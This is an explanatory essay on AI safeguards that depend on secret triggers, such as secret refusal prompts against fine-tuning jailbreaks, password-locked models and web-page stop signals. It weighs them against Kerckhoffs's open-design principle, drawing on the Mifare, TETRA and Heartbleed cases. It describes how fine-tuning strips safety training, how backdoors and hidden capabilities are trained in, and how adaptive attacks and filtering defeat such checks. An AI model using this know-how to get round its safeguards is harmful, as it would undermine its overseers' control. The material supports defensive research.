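# AI safety mechanisms that depend on a secret trigger

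## Hidden triggers and what an attacker must know to defeat them

Some AI safety techniques depend on a secret trigger, which is an input pattern (usually a phrase) that switches a model into a different behaviour. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for companies that let customers train a rented language model on their own examples. A handful of harmful examples can remove the model's built-in caution. To counter this, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests when a string of 150 random tokens (words and fragments of words) is present, and to answer ordinary requests as usual. The company then puts this string before every request, without showing it to customers.

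Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Customers use it to adapt or corrupt the model, and the company uses it to train the model to associate the random string with refusals. The company puts the string at the start of the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's input to govern the model's behaviour. All of this assumes that the company keeps the model on its own machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine every output.

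Security researchers would call this mechanism a backdoor, meaning trigger-dependent behaviour that someone trains or writes into a model and that ordinary use does not reveal. The classic backdoor is an attack. For example, an intruder might stamp a small pixel pattern on a fraction of the training images for a traffic-sign classifier and relabel those images as speed-limit signs. The trained model then reads real signs correctly unless they carry the pattern, in which case it classifies them as speed-limit signs. A protective trigger uses the same technique, but the developer installs it for safety.

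### The general form

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, brought several protective uses of backdoors under one formula:

$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=0\\ U(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=1\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, and $T$ is the trigger. The activation test $A$ equals 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The "utility function" $U(x)$ is the output the developer wants when the trigger is present. In the opening example, $T$ is the random string, and $U(x)$ is a refusal if the request is harmful and normal help otherwise.

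Most of the trouble sits in $A$. It can be a few lines of ordinary code in front of the model that compare strings, in which case it is exact. When a developer trains the condition into the model, nobody writes $A$ at all. The developer mixes plain examples $(x_c, y_c)$ with triggered ones $(x_f, y_f)$ and looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on both:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_c),\,y_c)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_f),\,y_f)\big]$$

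The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered examples count. The trained weights then serve as the activation test, since they alone determine which inputs set off the triggered behavior.

Li and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and four tasks, with 200 plain and 200 triggered examples for each task. In fourteen of the sixteen model-task pairs, the triggered behaviour appeared every time the trigger did. The lowest rate was 82%, for an access-control task on Google's Gemma-2-9B. A conventional password check that rejected 18% of correct passwords would be considered broken. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in at most 4% of cases, but these were ordinary prompts, so the result is weak evidence about prompts designed to activate the condition. An attacker can use any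 input that makes $A$ equal 1, and $T$ may be only one of many.

### What can be secret

The phrase "secret trigger" does not distinguish between three facts that a developer can disclose or withhold separately: that a mechanism exists, how it works, and the value of the trigger.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) tests a defence for image classifiers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The defender trains the model to assign a chosen label to any image containing a particular pattern, called a "trapdoor". An attacker searching for a tiny change that will fool the classifier tends to find the trapdoor, because training has made it the easiest way to produce that label. A detector then compares the image's internal activations with a stored signature of the trapdoor and raises an alarm if they match. The "static" adversary doesn't know about the defence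 and treats the model as unprotected. The "skilled" adversary knows that the model has trapdoors and that the detector examines internal activations, but doesn't know the pattern's shape or location. The "oracle" adversary also knows the exact pattern, including its intensity.

Only the static adversary does not know the mechanism exists, and the detector caught more than 94% of its attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An outside collaborator then built attacks tailored to its design, which made the detector less effective.

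A test on honeypots gives a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the method alone. Honeypots are decoy systems that attract intruders so that a defender can watch or delay them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites the test, which used Rouxii, an AI agent that probes computer systems for weaknesses. The agent identified honeypots correctly in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues about detecting them, and in 19% when it didn't. The test covered only one agent, and the honeypots were open-source, so anyone could study how they behave. Still, the wide gap suggests that some decoys depend on the intruder not thinking to check for them.

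The trigger's value, by contrast, can stay secret even if the developer publishes everything else. Wang and colleagues described their method in full and printed the 150 tokens from their experiments in an appendix, but this doesn't reveal the trigger of a provider who generates a new random string. They chose random tokens because a customer could guess a stock sentence about being a helpful assistant and then work on breaking its link to refusals.

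### Four uses of a hidden condition

In the opening example, the trigger switches protection on. The provider supplies the trigger with every request, so the attacker wants to remove it or overwrite its effect.

A secret trigger can instead unlock an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the formula, $f(x)$ is the weak answer and $U(x)$ is the strong one. Greenblatt and colleagues built these models so that evaluators could test whether their methods bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. They call a capability hidden from some party if a reasonable prompt would elicit it but that party does not know the prompt.

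Other researchers have since used the same lock for access control. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, think a password in the prompt is inherently weak for that purpose, because fine-tuning can often draw out the locked behaviour without it. Their key is instead a list of swaps among about 5% of the model's parameters, which an authorised user applies to turn the public model into the restricted one.

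A decoy such as the trapdoor has a trigger that the defender hopes the attacker will supply by mistake, but not all decoys need one. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) put the decoy in the output. They train a language model so that, when an attacker breaks through, its replies tend to look harmful to an automated judge but are of no practical use. An attacker who relies on such judges to sort thousands of replies then has to find a better judge or read the replies manually.

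The remaining use is stopping a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a test string in its documentation that makes the service break off with a refusal, so that programmers can check how their software handles refusals. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, placed text in web pages to halt malicious AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in this case through a browser. They distinguish failures of delivery, where the signal never reaches the agent, from failures of compliance, where the agent reads it and carries on. Their benchmark measures only compliance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who filters the page before the agent reads it. All four signals they tried also stopped harmless agents, so anyone can use such a signal against a legitimate agent. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*,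 records this misuse of Anthropic's test string, which Anthropic had patched by May 2026.

| Use | Example | Who normally supplies the trigger | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching protection on | Secret prompt of Wang and colleagues | The provider, with every request | To omit or overwrite it |
| Unlocking an ability | Password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues | An authorised user | To supply it, or an input that works like it |
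| Acting as a decoy | Trapdoors of Shan and colleagues | The attacker, by mistake | To avoid it |
| Stopping the model | Web-page signals of Lee and colleagues | Whoever wants the model to halt | To filter it out, or to fire it at someone else |

The harm a leak does follows from the last column. If an unlocking password leaks, the lock is useless. A leaked protective phrase does less harm by itself, because the provider still adds it to every request and the customer still needs a way to cancel its effect. A decoy may lose its purpose as soon as an attacker suspects it, well before anyone works out its exact form. A leaked stop signal helps both the operator of a malicious agent, who can now strip it out, and a vandal who wants to halt a harmless agent.

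### What the attacker can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks separately by the attacker's knowledge and access. An attacker can have one without the other. For example, the static adversary of Shan and colleagues has the entire model but doesn't know about trapdoors. A customer of the company in the opening example may have read the whole paper by Wang and colleagues but still only be able to type requests.

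An attacker with black-box access, the lowest of three levels, can only send requests to the model and read its replies. The public has this level of access to most commercial models. The secret string stays on the provider's servers, so the attacker has to find requests that make the model reveal the string or ignore it.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer writes part of the training data, while the provider runs the training, holds the weights and prepends the secret string. Even so, Wang and colleagues cite a result in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to compromise the safety training of an OpenAI model.

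White-box access means holding the weights. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an attacker who can run the model locally, modify any part of it and fine-tune it at will. No provider can log the attempts or limit their number. A protective string that a provider adds to each request offers no protection here, because the attacker runs the model without the provider. If the model instead relies on an unlocking password, the attacker must still find it or work around it.

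*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It concludes that removing safety training is far cheaper with public weights than through a fine-tuning service. Of the two prices given here, the one for the fine-tuning service is lower, but the models are too different for the comparison to show much. The paper's stronger argument is that releasing weights is irreversible. A provider can screen uploads to its fine-tuning service or withdraw a corrupted model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that the risks of a released model spread across borders and that nobody can reverse the release.

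With stop signals, the defender may be the one who lacks access to the agent. Lee and colleagues call a kill switch internal when it changes the agent's weights or system prompt, and external when it acts only through what the agent reads. A website owner under attack from a stranger's agent can use only the external kind and must treat the agent as a black box.

### Key or undisclosed design?

Auguste Kerckhoffs set down a rule in 1883 that security engineers have long followed, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A key is a small secret that its owner can easily replace and that nobody can work out by using or inspecting the system. Protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a mechanism works, or whether it exists, is called security through obscurity. The field is divided over whether a trigger is a key or only an undisclosed part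 of the design.

A random trigger is small and, on a provider's own servers, appears quick to replace. Li and colleagues needed about two and a half minutes of fine-tuning to install one in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Shan and colleagues expected to reset a trapdoor after any compromise. Nobody can replace a trigger in weights that strangers have already downloaded. It is harder to predict whether an attacker can work out the trigger, because training writes its effect into the same weights that produce every other output. Descriptions of triggers in the literature are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues call beneficial triggers "typically transparent and semantically meaningful", but the same paper also describes a "secret trigger key" that end users cannot see, and the two descriptions seem hard to reconcile for a single phrase.

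Advocates of open design argue that a trigger is part of the design, and that a good safeguard should still work after its developer publishes it. Others reply that a long random phrase on a provider's server is an ordinary key if the method is public and the provider can change the phrase. A third view is that the secret doesn't have to be sufficient on its own, because a secret that delays or exposes some attackers is useful alongside other safeguards. This fits the layered strategy of "defence-in-depth" that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers are adopting.

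## The case for designs that stay safe when published

The rule that only the key should need protecting began as advice to the French army. In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher, a method of scrambling messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The second, which is the one people quote, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget that the key must be replaceable.

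Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers that a whole army would use for years. He thought many ingenious tricks would do for a few people exchanging letters over a short period. He used "secret" to mean the material parts of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. If too many people held a system that had to stay secret, the enemy could capture it in any engagement where one of them fought, even if no clerk ever took a bribe. He wanted the army to give up its code dictionary and accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

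Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, turned this into a formal assumption. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key:

$$E = T_i M$$

Here $M$ is the message, $E$ is the scrambled version, and $i$ is the key, which picks one transformation $T_i$ out of the family. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the entire family and how likely the sender is to choose each key. The enemy lacks only the value of $i$. All the secrecy comes from the other keys that the sender might have chosen. A system with a single key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its only transformation.

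An obvious objection is that real codebreakers often don't know which method they are facing. Shannon answered that the choice of method can count as part of the key. On his measure, a key drawn evenly from $n$ possibilities is worth $\log_2 n$ bits, so if the enemy also has to guess which of $m$ equally likely designs is in use, the total is

$$\log_2 m+\log_2 n .$$

If the enemy can think of a thousand designs, hiding the right one adds about ten bits of uncertainty, which a designer could also get by making the key ten bits longer. This calculation doesn't work for an entirely new design, because the enemy can't list it as a candidate. For that case, Shannon instead said that the designer has to expect the enemy to discover the design eventually.

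Shannon also left concealment systems, such as invisible ink, out of his theory. In these systems the enemy doesn't know that there is a message, and he considered this mainly a problem of psychology. A backdoor that protects only while nobody suspects it is more like invisible ink than a cipher.

By the 1970s the same question had come up for shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made open design one of eight principles for controlling access to data. They wrote that a mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on the ignorance of potential attackers. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one of them deserves careful review but may still be sound. They also noted that some people used to military security agreed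 that a design should be able to survive publication, but would keep it secret anyway, because this makes an attack harder and raises the attacker's risk of detection.

### Leaks, replacement, review and measurement

The most familiar argument for the rule is that designs leak. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. An attacker can get a copy from any customer who has one, much as an enemy could capture one on Kerckhoffs's battlefield. The argument is stronger when there are more copies. It is close to decisive for an open-weight model and considerably weaker for a filter that one company runs on its own servers.

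A leak also does more harm when the secret is the design. A new key takes a moment to generate, but a new design takes time to invent, test and distribute, and users stay exposed in the meantime. Kerckhoffs warned against relying too much on key changes, though. He disagreed with some authorities of his day, who argued that a battlefield order needs only three or four hours of secrecy and that a weak cipher will do if the army can change keys whenever it wants. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve the town. An enemy who has solved one message can also immediately read every later one under the same key. And he thought it a mistake to count on key changes in the confusion of a long campaign. The same doubt applies to a company that could replace its trigger in minutes but doesn't know that anyone has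 found it.

Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use won't reveal an error that allows unauthorised access, because ordinary users don't try improper routes. This problem is especially acute for protective triggers, since ordinary use is not supposed to reveal them. If the design is public, many people can look for such errors without the review exposing any secrets, and a sceptical customer can check the system before relying on it.

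Even if a mechanism's weak point stays secret, its owner can't tell how much protection the secrecy gives. The protection from a key can be calculated. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible values. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. The owner can compare the number of possible values with the number of guesses an attacker could make, and choose a longer password. No similar calculation is possible for a mechanism that is safe only because nobody has noticed its weak point, since an attacker defeats it by finding an error and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

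Kerckhoffs told a story about overconfidence in ciphers. During a war between Russia and Turkey, the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch on a Sunday, when the head of its cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer, who was his son, to try without it. The officer deciphered it within a few hours. The ministry evidently had no idea how quickly a skilled reader could break its cipher, and Kerckhoffs partly blamed this overconfidence on the lack of serious work on codebreaking.

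### The Mifare Classic card

The Mifare Classic is a cheap contactless card for bus fares and office doors. It dates from 1994, according to a timeline in Teuwen (2024). *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) put the number in use at about 200 million. Its maker, NXP (formerly part of Philips), kept secret both the cipher, Crypto-1, and the exchange by which a card and a reader prove to each other that they hold the same key. The keys were ordinary secrets, which operators set before issuing the cards.

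Those keys were only 48 bits long, so there were about 280 trillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a moderately funded attacker could search all the keys of an older standard cipher with 56-bit keys, which had 256 times as many. To search the Mifare keys, however, an attacker first had to know the cipher. Nohl, Evans and colleagues concluded in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008) that the card's security in practice had rested mainly on the belief that its cipher was secret.

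Researchers uncovered the secret design of NXP's Mifare cipher with modest equipment. They dissolved cards in acetone to free the chips, polished the chips down layer by layer and photographed the layers through an ordinary microscope. Software then sorted the several thousand logic gates in the pictures into about 70 types. The researchers knew the cipher must contain a 48-bit register, so they looked for one and found it in a corner of the chip. NXP had not tried to disguise the circuit. The researchers announced their results at a hacker congress on 28 December 2007, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). The design had stayed hidden for 14 years while the company shipped more than a billion units.

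The card was weaker than its short key alone made it. When a card and a reader authenticate each other, the card sends a random number so that a recorded answer can't be reused. The Mifare generator could produce only 65,535 values, ran through them all every 0.6 seconds and returned to the same starting point each time the card powered up. An attacker who controlled the timing could therefore get the same "random" number every time. The reset served no purpose and required extra circuitry. Trying every key would take under 50 minutes on a bank of programmable chips, and Nohl and colleagues calculated that the other flaws would cut this to minutes for an attacker who prepared tables in advance.

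Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands worked out the cipher without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that imitated a card, and recorded how readers responded to it. They filled some gaps by guessing that Crypto-1 resembled another NXP cipher already described online. Their best attack recovered a key in under a second from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. They had drawn on the December talk and took part of the cipher's description from Nohl and colleagues, so this wasn't an independent discovery, but it suggests how much easier the work becomes after a partial leak. Earlier, in March 2008, de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia (2008), in *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic*, read and altered data on cards without knowing the cipher. They did this by recovering the keystream, the sequence of bits that the cipher mixes with the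 message.

Official estimates of how long the chip would protect systems were poor. The Dutch government was planning a national travel card on the same chip and had commissioned a report on the risk. According to Nohl's *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1*, the report came out on 29 February 2008, confirmed the weaknesses and predicted that systems would stay secure for about another two years. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* dates its team's finding to 7 March, one week later. NXP tried to suppress the finding in court and failed.

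Replacing the design took years. Transport for London, whose Oyster card used the MIFARE Classic chip, started moving to a stronger NXP card in 2009. A spokesperson quoted in SecureIDNews (2010) said ticket offices would swap the old cards gradually, as passengers topped them up, renewed them or lost them. The plan also covered more than a million discount passes for pensioners, NFC Times reported. ITSO, which oversees transport smartcards in Britain, barred operators from issuing new Classic cards after 2009 but let existing ones run until the end of 2016, according to Electronic Payments International. Elsewhere the cards stayed in use. Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* still described them as widely used in 2024, and Security Affairs blamed inertia and the cost of replacing infrastructure.

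Publishing the design in 1994 would have helped in part. Nohl and colleagues thought that a 64-bit cipher with much better random numbers would have fitted into the same area of silicon, so an outside reviewer could have improved the card at no extra manufacturing cost. But they also doubted that a circuit that small could hold a strong cipher, and cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much as the Classic, which sold for 50 euro cents. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that 14 years is a long time for a bus ticket to stay secure. Nohl (2008) concedes in conference slides that obscurity adds security in the short run. But the owners couldn't choose when that protection would end, and it ended for every card at once.

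Researchers studying the card's successors found something closer to a secret trigger. In 2020 the Chinese manufacturer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a compatible chip with countermeasures against the known attacks. Quarkslab, the security company where Teuwen works, found a hardware backdoor in it, a hidden key that opens the card without any of the keys its operator has set. According to Security Boulevard's *Backdoor in RFID Cards for Offices, Hotels Can Lead to Instant Cloning* (2024), this key was the same on every card of that model, and anyone who has it can recover all the other keys on a card within minutes. Because every card shared the hidden key, the backdoor was a system with one key in Shannon's terms.

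### TETRA police radio

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and industrial operators use in more than a hundred countries. The European standards body ETSI published the standard in the 1990s but gave the encryption algorithms only to parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. The algorithms stayed secret for more than two decades. In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, described in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* how they had extracted the algorithms from a commercially available radio.

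One of the algorithms, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key and shrinks it to 32 bits before it encrypts anything. An attacker has to try only $2^{32}$ keys, about 4.3 billion, which takes minutes on consumer hardware. Searching the full 80 bits would take $2^{48}$ times as much work. The researchers called the shrinking step a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export-control rules had determined the algorithm's strength. Under either explanation, a customer who read "80-bit key" could not have known that the effective key was only 32 bits. If the design had been public, a sceptical buyer could have checked.

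The researchers also found that, whichever algorithm they used, radios accepted an unauthenticated time signal, which an attacker could forge to make them reuse a keystream. Manufacturers could address this flaw with new software, but they could not patch TEA1, so its users had to move to another algorithm or add a separate layer of end-to-end encryption. ETSI had kept TEA2, the algorithm of European police forces, just as secret, yet Meijer and colleagues found no comparable weakness in it, a result that favours the other side of the debate.

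In 2025 the same company examined the end-to-end layer, whose design was also secret. One radio maker's product used AES, a public cipher that researchers have studied for more than twenty years, but first cut the 128-bit key to 56 bits, the key length that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had searched in 1998. An operator who added this layer because of the 2023 findings would have replaced one hidden weakness with another. A public cipher doesn't make a system open if the steps around it stay secret. The researchers also reported that the earlier fix for the time-signal flaw was ineffective. ETSI had decided in late 2023 to publish the TETRA algorithms.

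### Publication without review

Open designs fail too, and the standard example is Heartbleed. In April 2014 researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported this bug in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message and claim that it was much longer. The code never compared the stated length with the real one, so the server would return up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in its memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private key. Anyone could have read that code, which had been in a released version for just over two years.

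Critics of the open-design rule are right that publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only that an open design lets people examine it. OpenSSL, for example, had a handful of developers, most of them unpaid, and the companies that depended on it had mostly assumed that others were checking the code.

Still, Heartbleed is weak evidence for secrecy. A closed program with the same mistake would have returned the same memory, and an attacker could have found the mistake by sending malformed messages without seeing any code. Heartbleed was also far quicker to repair than Mifare. The developers released a corrected version on the day the bug became public, and site owners could install it and then generate new keys. Many were slow to do so, but nobody had to invent a new cipher or reissue millions of cards. Heartbleed does show that the developer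 of a safety trigger can claim the benefits of openness only after people who want to break the published method have tried.

### How the rule entered machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up the rule in their work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to make a model give a wrong answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

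$$\max_{x':\;\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)$$

The attacker looks for an altered input $x'$, within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, that maximises the loss $L$, which measures how far the output $f(x')$ is from the correct answer $y$. The attacker usually does this by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input changes the loss. A defence that scrambles or flattens the gradient makes this search fail, but it doesn't remove the inputs that fool the model, and an attacker who finds them another way can still use them.

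In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured how common such defences were, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed security against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The researchers adapted their attack to each defence while keeping to the limits its paper had set on the attacker. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, for instance, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

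The inventors of these defences published their methods, but the defences hid information that the attacks of the time happened to need. The inventors treated the failure of those attacks as a measure of safety. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published language-model safeguards and found that attackers who adapt to a defence also get past most of them.

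Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, considered what each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles would mean for a trained model. Papernot expected keeping a model hidden to offer little protection. An insider may leak it, or someone may extract it from a device that runs it. An attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute on the model's answers to well-chosen inputs. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original, because different models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

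Papernot also discussed watermarking, a relative of the protective trigger, in which a model's owner trains it to respond in a set way to a secret input and can later use that input to recognise stolen copies. A defender who removes an intruder's backdoor moves second and can study what is there, whereas one who plants a trigger and then releases the model moves first, and the attacker can work on it at leisure. Papernot thought the second mover had the advantage, because removing such an association was easier than inserting one that lasts, at least when the trigger is unlike ordinary training data, as a string of 150 random tokens certainly is. The argument assumes an attacker who can change the model, so it applies most to triggers in open weights, somewhat to those in a fine-tuning service, and hardly at all where customers can only send prompts.

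### Two conditions for a legitimate secret

Open design allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that attackers know exactly how a defence works, even when they can only send queries. But a defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, provided that it generally meets the two conditions for a key. It must be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak, and non-extractable, meaning that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

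A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input passes. Attackers may know the distribution, but they can't know the next draw, and the last one is of no use to them. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a defence that adds one fixed random vector $r$ to every output. An attacker who knows what the model $f$ would have returned without the defence needs a single query:

$$r = \text{observed output}(x) - f(x)$$

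Every answer contains enough information to recover the vector, so randomness alone doesn't make it a key, even if the defender can replace it in a second.

Mifare operators could change the keys on their cards, which met the condition on replacement, but a genuine reader revealed enough for an attacker to recover a key in under a second. The backdoor key in the Chinese chip met neither condition, because it was fixed in the hardware of every card and Teuwen recovered it by testing cards. Experiments are needed to find out whether queries can extract a protective trigger, and the open-design view requires testing against attackers who know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't, such as the static adversary in the trapdoor tests, and regard a defence's success against them as a bare minimum.

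They also don't think many ordinary tests can fill the gap. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

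## The case for treating a trigger as a secret key

The open-design rule permits a small secret that meets the two conditions for a key, so someone who accepts the rule can still defend a protective trigger. A developer could publish the method, the training recipe and the test results, and hide only the trigger, a random string.

Researchers made the same claim for image classifiers several years earlier. In 2018 Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy proposed scrambling each image with a secret key before the classifier reads it. They cited Kerckhoffs and assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and the training data but not the key. AprilPyone and Kiya published a version in 2020 that transforms the image block by block. These defences did well against gradient-based attacks, because an attacker needs to know the transformation to follow the gradient. But AprilPyone and Kiya soon reported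 that key-based defences were not effective enough against attacks that only query the finished classifier, which require neither the gradient nor the key. A language model's trigger mechanism therefore also needs more than a secret key to be secure.

### How the secret prompt works

The best-developed example for language models is a 150-token secret prompt that the provider adds to every request. In *BackdoorAlign*, the final version of their paper, Wang, Li and colleagues tested it mainly against a customer whose training file contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each example had a system prompt telling the model to always carry out users' instructions.

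To defend against this, the provider prepares eleven safety examples, each pairing a harmful question with a refusal. Wang and colleagues chose one question from each of eleven categories of harm, such as malware, fraud and privacy violation, and had the undamaged Llama model write the refusals. The provider then draws 150 random tokens and places them before the system prompt in only the eleven safety examples. It adds these examples to the customer's file and trains the model on all 111 examples together.

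The training minimises a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,u_i)\;+\sum_{i=N+1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s\,\Vert\, s_i,\,u_i)$$

In each example, $u_i$ is the user's question, $s_i$ is the system prompt and $a_i$ is the answer. The secret string is $s$, and $s\,\Vert\,s_i$ is that string followed by the system prompt. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer, so a smaller sum means the model is more likely to produce the answers in the file. Here $N$ is 100 and $M$ is 111. The first part pushes the model to comply with harmful requests, and the second pushes it to refuse.

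The system prompts in the two groups of examples differ only in the string, so the model can satisfy both parts of the sum by learning to refuse when the string is present. Wang and colleagues think the attacker's examples may even help, because they show the model harmful answers when the string is absent.

Wang and colleagues argue that eleven examples are too few to make the model refuse everything when the string is present. The original model already refuses harmful questions, so the training only has to link that behaviour to the string. It has never learned to refuse ordinary questions, and would need far more examples to start doing so. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat with the string in place answered 51.88% of questions correctly in their tests on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, compared with 51.11% for the attacked model without a defence.

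### How much the string adds

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 275 harmful questions kept out of the training data. They counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

| Condition | Attack success, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| Attacked, no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
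| Attacked, eleven safety examples without the string | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| Attacked, eleven safety examples with the string | 3.64% | 14.91% |
| The same protected model, with the string left out of requests | 26.18% | Not reported |

On Llama, the protected model failed to refuse ten of the 275 questions, only one more than the original model. The protection was less complete on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the protected model failed to refuse 41 questions, compared with 15 before the attack. Wang and colleagues say their method works even better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama, because the string gives a larger improvement over plain safety examples.

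Most of the gain comes from training the model to associate the string with safe responses. When Wang and colleagues added the string to requests for a model trained on plain safety examples, attack success barely changed, from 34.91% to 33.09%. When they removed it from requests to the protected model, attack success rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. That is still below 34.91%, so some protection may remain without the string, although this is one comparison on one model.

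Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure because the list includes the words "illegal" and "OpenAI", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. In one of the paper's sample replies, a corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo explains how to distribute pirated films and then apologises for not helping with the dark web. The apology alone would get this reply counted as a refusal. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average was 4.86 after the attack, 4.55 with plain safety examples and 1.73 with the string. The benefit of the string therefore doesn't depend on the phrase list, and plain safety examples look even weaker by GPT-4's grades.

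A real customer would probably mix harmful examples with ordinary work. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama by adding the 100 harmful examples to 1,000 examples of a useful task. When the task was summarising conversations, attack success was 72.00% without a defence, 22.55% with plain safety examples and 10.55% with the string. When the task was writing database queries, the figures were 55.64%, 14.55% and 6.91%. The model's score on the customer's task fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for queries.

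A provider could keep the trigger secret and still lose much of the benefit by choosing safety examples poorly. With one example per category, the attack success rate on Llama was 3.64%. It was 7.64% with eleven examples picked at random, and 20.73% with eleven questions written by a language model.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues can be read as an argument against having a secret at all. They increased the number of plain safety examples until these matched the protection of the secret string. Attack success was 33.09% with 100 examples, 9.82% with 200, and 4.73% with 300. A provider willing to add 300 examples could therefore get nearly the same protection on this test without a secret. Training on the attacker's 100 examples took about 16 seconds per epoch (one pass through the data), so 300 more would add perhaps 50 seconds, which is a small burden. But larger customer files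 might need many more plain examples, and a large block of refusals might interfere with the customer's own task. For this attack, the string mainly reduces the number of safety examples the provider needs.

### How hard the string is to guess

The nominal secrecy of a random string is easy to calculate. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the provider draws each of the 150 tokens independently and evenly, the string is worth

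$$\log_2\!\big(32{,}000^{150}\big)=150\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 150\times 14.97\approx 2{,}245\ \text{bits}.$$

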